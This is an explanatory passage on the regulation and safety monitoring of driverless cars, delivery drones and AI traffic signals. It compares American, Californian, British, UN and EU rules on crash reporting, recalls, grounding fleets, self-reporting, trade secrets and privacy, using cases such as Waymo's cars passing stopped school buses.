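Engineers can learn faster by testing the cause directly. They can replay every recorded encounter through the new software and count how often it would have driven past the bus. They can also hire a bus and stage several hundred stops with low sun, wide roads and other cars driving past. These tests show whether a known fault is gone, but only real encounters can reveal another fault like the wrong answer in January.

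Human drivers would be a useful comparison group, since the same cameras record them. If the rate at which they pass stopped school buses stays level while Waymo's falls, a change in bus routes or camera coverage is unlikely to explain the drop. The comparison would also test Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers. That claim is plausible, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January presumably had human drivers, but Waymo has published no per-encounter figures to support it.

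Waymo's wider safety record, which it cites in reply to questions about the buses, doesn't show how safe its cars are around stopped school buses. The cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do over the same distance, but only a tiny part of that distance involves stopped school buses. The cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse at stopping for school buses. Waymo also argued in the recall report that the cars' ability to detect pedestrians and avoid collisions was unaffected while they passed the buses. That ability lowers the risk, but a child who runs out from behind a bus would have to rely on it alone, without the added protection of the stopped traffic that the law requires.

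Waymo's software will also have changed by the time anyone reaches a verdict on the fix. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should treat software that changes over time. The August 2025 release introduced the flaw by changing predictions about other vehicles, so Waymo would need to repeat its school bus tests for every release, including those unrelated to buses.

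## Who must monitor, report and stop

The federal crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report that its cars had passed stopped school buses, because the cars hit nothing. NHTSA opened its inquiry based on a news report. A law on autonomous systems can create four separate duties: to monitor the system, to report what goes wrong, to act on it, and to let someone outside the company check. Most laws set strict requirements for one or two of these duties and few for the others.

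### Crash reports and recalls on American roads

The main federal reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which applies to a list of named manufacturers and operators. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. There are two deadlines for driverless cars:

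- *Five calendar days* after the company learns of a crash that killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, set off an airbag or led to a vehicle being towed.
- *The 15th of the following month* for other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car was the only vehicle involved, or the car struck another vehicle or an object.

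A company usually doesn't have to report it when another driver gently bumps its stationary driverless car. But the order counts a car as involved in a crash, even if it touched nothing, when someone alleges that its braking contributed to a collision behind it. Drivers made this allegation in Denver in August 2026.

The five days start when the company has "notice", which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company cannot wait until it has verified the facts. A late, incomplete or false report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that daily rate, a report filed 30 days late could cost about $836,000.

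Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) defends dropping this deadline, arguing that it forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. It adds that most companies contacted NHTSA directly after a notable crash. The argument is reasonable for ordinary crashes, but voluntary contact is least dependable when a company has something to hide. Cruise's first written reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

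The duty to act comes from federal vehicle safety law. A manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the defect for free. Courts have held that a company cannot postpone this duty by declining to reach a conclusion, but outsiders can rarely tell when it should have reached one. Waymo filed its school bus recall three weeks after it finished updating the cars.

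NHTSA can demand documents, open an investigation and eventually order a recall, after giving the manufacturer a chance to respond. It cannot take a fleet off the road overnight through this process. Speed is a concern for ordinary recalls too, and Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a November workshop on ways to expedite them.

Federal rules impose no general duty to monitor a driverless fleet in service. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects that driverless-car companies "normally monitor all crashes". This is probably true of companies that run their own taxis, but it is not a requirement. In June 2026 the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

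The next month, the US transport secretary sent Congress a letter asking for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the secretary also asked for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, and for an end to limits on how many driverless vehicles a company may deploy. A single bill could therefore require companies to monitor their vehicles while weakening states' power to enforce such a requirement.

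NHTSA already has more control over one company, Zoox. In July 2026 it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, although they do not meet certain federal standards written for cars with drivers. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a condition that lets the agency issue operational authorisations and update them as the technology matures. NHTSA can attach such a condition because Zoox needed an exemption, which a company whose cars meet every existing standard does not need.

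### California's permit rules

California requires one permit for testing and another for commercial deployment, so it can set conditions in advance. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised stricter rules on 28 April 2026 that address all four duties.

Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*, a company that operates cars without a driver must certify that it continuously monitors the condition of each car and the radio link over a redundant network. It must also describe which data it monitors and what happens when the link fails. Each car must record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years.

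Companies have to report more than crashes. The table shows how the federal order and the state rules apply to five events, two of them similar to incidents in Austin and San Francisco. The state's reporting requirements depend on the type of permit.

| Event | NHTSA's order | California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi hits a cyclist | Report within five days | Collision report |
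| It scrapes a bollard, causing $300 of damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | Collision report |
| It passes a stopped school bus | None | Reply within 72 hours if an officer issues a notice |
| It gets stuck at a dark junction | None | Immobilisation report |
| It brakes hard and hits nothing | None | Hard-braking report |

The last three rows contain the leading indicators. California also collects the miles driven, so the state can calculate rates.

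Since 1 July 2026, the rules have also required staff who can see what the car is doing to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, one call to Waymo waited 53 minutes. Officials can also send an electronic message closing an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. That deadline applies only to sending the instruction, so a car stuck behind other traffic may stay much longer.

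The DMV has unusually flexible enforcement powers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive. A regulator that can only revoke a permit may hesitate, because revocation ends the whole service. With a narrower power, it could keep cars off certain streets during school hours while engineers work on a fix.

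Companies have legitimate complaints about how much discretion California's rules give officials. The DMV can revoke a permit for an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies also need a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including adding days of operation, and a modification can require more test miles and a revised safety case. The delay could discourage useful changes, but expanding into new conditions without new evidence would be worse.

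### Britain and the United Nations

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must monitor how well authorised vehicles perform on the road and publish reports. The company that obtains the authorisation answers for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys with no responsible person on board.

The Act treats misleading a regulator more severely than American law usually does. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it had to provide, and the maximum sentence for individuals is higher if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Each company must also name a person responsible for the information it supplies. Regulators can fine companies, order changes and suspend an authorisation.

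Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. Most of this depends on further regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations has been preparing a regulation on automated driving systems that would apply in countries that accept its vehicle approvals, including Japan, the UK and EU members. A manufacturer would need an audited safety management system and a safety case before approval. It would then have to monitor its vehicles in service, report serious events and send regular summaries to the authority that approved the vehicles.

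The UN working party that drafted the regulation approved the text in January 2026. Governments were due to vote on it in June, and the rules were due to take effect in early 2027. The United States does not use this approval system, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A parallel UN text is open to the United States, but it would not bind anyone there until the country passed its own regulation.

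### Drones

Amazon delivers packages by drone under Part 135, the FAA's rules for commercial carriers. Operators must notify the NTSB immediately if a drone accident kills or seriously injures someone, or substantially damages a drone that has an airworthiness certificate or approval. They have ten days to file a written report. The FAA can immediately suspend a carrier's certificate by emergency order, a power that NHTSA lacks over car companies. The carrier can appeal to the NTSB.

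The FAA has proposed new rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Ray (2026) explains in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* that the rules would replace case-by-case exemptions with standing requirements for operators and for the outside services that support them. The operating company would bear more of the responsibility than an individual pilot. It would appoint an operations supervisor to answer for all flights and flight coordinators to oversee particular ones. Operators would have to keep records and report certain events to the FAA, and those that need the higher of two levels of approval would also need a safety management system.

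The outside services would share the duty to monitor drones. Under a companion rule set, Part 146, the FAA would certify companies that exchange flight plans between operators and check that each drone stays on its planned route. If a drone strayed, the service would warn other operators nearby. But it would have had no information about the Tolleson crane unless someone had reported it.

The proposed Part 108 would also give part of the duty to watch to pilots of ordinary aircraft, who gain nothing from a drone's delivery. In some airspace, pilots who do not broadcast their aircraft's position electronically would have to give way to drones. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026) reports that, according to the FAA, more than half of the first round of comments were about these right-of-way rules. The objection is understandable, since a small drone is hard to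 see from a cockpit.

AVweb reported that on 3 December 2026 the final rule was still under White House review, where it had been since July. The legal deadline was 7 December. While the rule is pending, operators depend on exemptions and waivers. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) describes a newer kind of waiver that does not require applicants to show a public benefit, though the FAA says it will apply the same safety test as before.

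European Union Regulation 2021/664 sets rules for shared drone airspace, which it calls U-space. Once a national government designates the airspace, drone operators there must use certified services that broadcast each drone's identity and position, warn of restricted areas, approve flight plans and report nearby traffic. The government can also require a service that detects drones leaving their approved route.

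Regulation 376/2014 sets a separate reporting duty in European aviation law. Staff have 72 hours to report a significant event to their organisation, which has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the organisation finds a real or potential risk, it must also send the authority its first analysis within 30 days. For small drones that need no certificate or declaration, the duty applies only if someone is killed or seriously injured or if a crewed aircraft is involved. National governments set the penalties.

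### Traffic signals under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the main law that could require a city to monitor its signal software. Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails.

The law excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so an adaptive signal with a basic max-pressure controller probably falls outside it, while a controller trained by reinforcement learning would count as AI. A supplier could also argue that its software only adjusts timing and that the conflict monitor handles safety. This is plausible for conflicting greens but not for crossing times, which the monitor does not check.

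For systems that qualify, the Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the software supplier, and the deployer, usually the city:

- *Article 26* requires the city to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the city has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authority and suspend use.
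- *Article 72* requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan.
- *Article 73* requires the supplier to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, each country decides how far such fines apply to public bodies, which own most traffic signals.

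These duties would not cover most of the unintended outcomes of signal timing. A serious incident requires something like a death, serious harm to health or serious damage to property, so a two-minute wait at a kerb does not count. The definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so a death after someone gave up waiting and crossed on red might count, but the connection would be hard to prove.

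The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly, but those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A city that wants protection sooner can write the same monitoring and reporting duties into its contract with the supplier.

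The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to driverless cars and drones that EU vehicle or aviation law already governs. Instead, the European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. This avoids two approvals for one car, but robotaxi companies do not have to meet the AI Act's deadlines.

### Who may ground a fleet

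Someone inside the company must notice the event, recognise that a legal deadline applies and have the authority to stop the service. A safety management system is the set of policies, roles and routines for doing this. In American aviation it has four parts: a safety policy, a process for assessing risks, checks that the controls work, and training and communication.

Part 5 of the FAA's existing rules requires a named accountable executive who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and remains responsible for safety. Carriers like Amazon must have a safety management system that meets Part 5 by 28 May 2027, whatever happens to Part 108. According to the NTSB, Uber had neither a safety division nor a dedicated safety manager when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

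An accountable executive cannot make every decision. The seven minutes available at Tolleson were hardly enough to find a senior manager and explain what had happened. The authority to stop therefore has to belong to people who are on duty. One workable arrangement, invented for illustration, is:

| What stops | Who can order it | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | The on-board software or any remote supervisor | A remote supervisor |
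| New trips on a route or in a district | Any remote supervisor | The safety manager on duty |
| One software version | The safety manager on duty | A safety committee, after testing |
| The whole fleet | The safety manager on duty or the accountable executive | The accountable executive, with written reasons |

Stopping is deliberately easier than restarting because wrongly continuing may injure someone, while wrongly stopping usually loses the company some deliveries or fares. The company also has to protect staff from criticism when they stop the service over a false alarm, or they will hesitate the next time.

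Grounding a fleet can itself be dangerous. If 800 driverless taxis all stopped where they were, they would block a city as badly as the power cut did. An order to ground the fleet should therefore normally mean that the taxis take no new trips, finish or shorten their current ones and return to base. They should stop immediately only if continuing to drive is more dangerous than blocking the road.

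The bonuses of managers who decide whether to pause operations should not depend on the number of trips, and the company should set the conditions for a pause in advance. Amazon kept delivering after the Pendleton crashes, and Waymo kept driving at school times in Austin. Neither company has published such conditions, so outsiders cannot judge either decision against them.

The system must also pass on news of incidents quickly. Under NHTSA's order, a company may have notice of a crash as soon as a customer-service agent reads a complaint. If the complaint waits in a queue over a long weekend, most of the five days allowed for reporting will have passed before the safety staff see it. Every team that might hear of an incident needs a single place to report it, with the time recorded.

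### Companies that report on themselves

Nearly all of these laws rely on the company to describe its own failures. Companies have good reasons to prefer this, since they hold the sensor logs, know what the software was doing and can explain an event that an outsider might misread. NHTSA also points out that independent verification would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh.

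Delay is a good reason not to check reports before they are filed, but they can still be audited later. NHTSA says it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. An auditor could use such comparisons to estimate how many crashes go unreported. If the police recorded 40 reportable crashes and the company had reported 36 of them, it probably reported about 90% of all its reportable crashes. That estimate would be too high if companies were more likely to report crashes that the police also recorded.

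Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that the duty to report a crash depends on receiving notice of it, so a manufacturer that collects little data from its cars may learn of few crashes. It cites Ford's BlueCruise, which assists a human driver. Ford learned of one fatal crash from social media after two weeks, and of another from NTSB investigators after a month. Ford collected data to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed its data collection to transmit information about crashes.

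Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to detect crashes to be required to do so. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and replied that it already covers information from any source. That reply does not answer the objection, because a company can still report only the information it receives. The gap is smaller for robotaxis, whose operators monitor them constantly, than for privately owned cars.

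Self-reporting can also reward a company for not looking for reportable events. If two fleets each have 100 such events, and one company finds 95 while the other finds 60, the second will appear 37% safer. Regulators can reduce this incentive by auditing how companies find events and by penalising concealment far more than the event.

Aviation rules encourage employees to report problems. European law forbids employers to punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk. The FAA's rules require a confidential reporting system for employees. No one can use the NTSB's findings on the cause of an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Critics could fairly say that this protects companies as well, so the protection should cover honest reports of mistakes but never false reports.

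The NTSB is also the best American model of independent access to evidence. It can obtain recordings and interview staff instead of relying on the company's summary. But it investigates few cases and can only make recommendations, so it can't replace routine checks. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, wants policy based on oversight rather than "unverified assurances from industry", according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Truckers may lose work to driverless vehicles, but that does not make the point wrong.

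### Trade secrets and the cost of reporting

NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders need these items to detect drift. They need the version to tell whether crashes rose after an update, and the domain status to tell whether the car was in conditions for which the safety case had evidence.

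Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Companies reply that a competitor could use system versions and crash narratives to follow their engineering progress, and NHTSA must respect legitimate trade secrets. The agency has made some effort to limit the secrecy by requiring companies to justify each confidentiality request and mark the exact words in the narrative that they want to withhold.

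NHTSA could easily resolve the conflict over software versions by publishing a code for each version, such as A or B, that reveals nothing about its contents but lets researchers group crashes by version. Narratives are harder to handle, though a fixed set of questions could extract the essential facts, such as whether the car struck the other party or the other party struck it.

Mislabelling, as well as secrecy, weakens the public data. On its page about the order, NHTSA warns that companies have sometimes labelled driver assistance as fully automated driving, and vice versa. Anyone who counts driverless crashes from these files has to correct such errors first.

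Some commenters also asked NHTSA to collect each fleet's mileage. It declined, saying that the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects and not a way to compare companies. Without mileage, however, the order gives little warning of slow deterioration. NHTSA can request the figures during an investigation, but by then it already suspects a problem. A monthly total would need careful definitions but would add little work, since the companies surely know how far their cars drive.

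The agency expects about 9,574 reports a year from roughly 110 companies, including those on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. It assumes each report takes two hours and estimates the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or around $22,000 per company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, was among those that questioned the estimates. Five times that cost would still be small for a large robotaxi operator, though perhaps not for a start-up with ten vehicles.

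Complaints about the burden of reporting are more justified when rules overlap. Covington notes that California's reports overlap with the federal ones and with those of other authorities. NHTSA wants one national system to replace a "patchwork" of state rules. A single form would save effort and make the data easier to compare. It would need to cover stuck cars and hard braking, though, because regulators would lose that data if Congress replaced California's reports with the current federal order.

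NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses because of the burden, and a separate legal report for each one would be excessive. Companies could instead report a monthly count, using a common definition, along with their mileage. This would provide much of the benefit with far less work, and the agency could ask for details if a company's rate changed.

### The privacy of people nearby

Better monitoring means more recording of people without their consent. A driverless taxi films pedestrians all day, and a delivery drone may film the garden next door. Others may want the footage for purposes unrelated to safety. In 2025 the Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car while looking for a hit-and-run driver. Catching that driver served the public, but a fleet that routinely supplied the police with video would be a surveillance network that no city had approved.

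Companies sometimes cite privacy to withhold information that wouldn't compromise anyone's privacy. Nuro did this when it declined to disclose how often its vehicles need help, but a total number of requests identifies no one. Mileage, software versions and counts of hard braking don't identify anyone either, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold any of this information.

EU data protection law requires an operator that records video of identifiable people to have a legal basis for doing so, to collect no more than it needs and to delete the recordings when it no longer needs them. The operator can often store speeds, positions and distances and discard the video. It can also blur faces in the clips that most of its staff see, keep the originals for investigators and refuse requests for footage that come without a court order.

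Deleting recordings makes safety work harder, because engineers need the original images to replay old trips through different software versions. Blurring the images could change the result. A company could keep full recordings of crashes and near misses for several years, along with a small random sample of ordinary trips, and delete the rest within weeks. It needs the random sample to find faults that look like ordinary driving in the log, as may have happened when Waymo's cars passed school buses.
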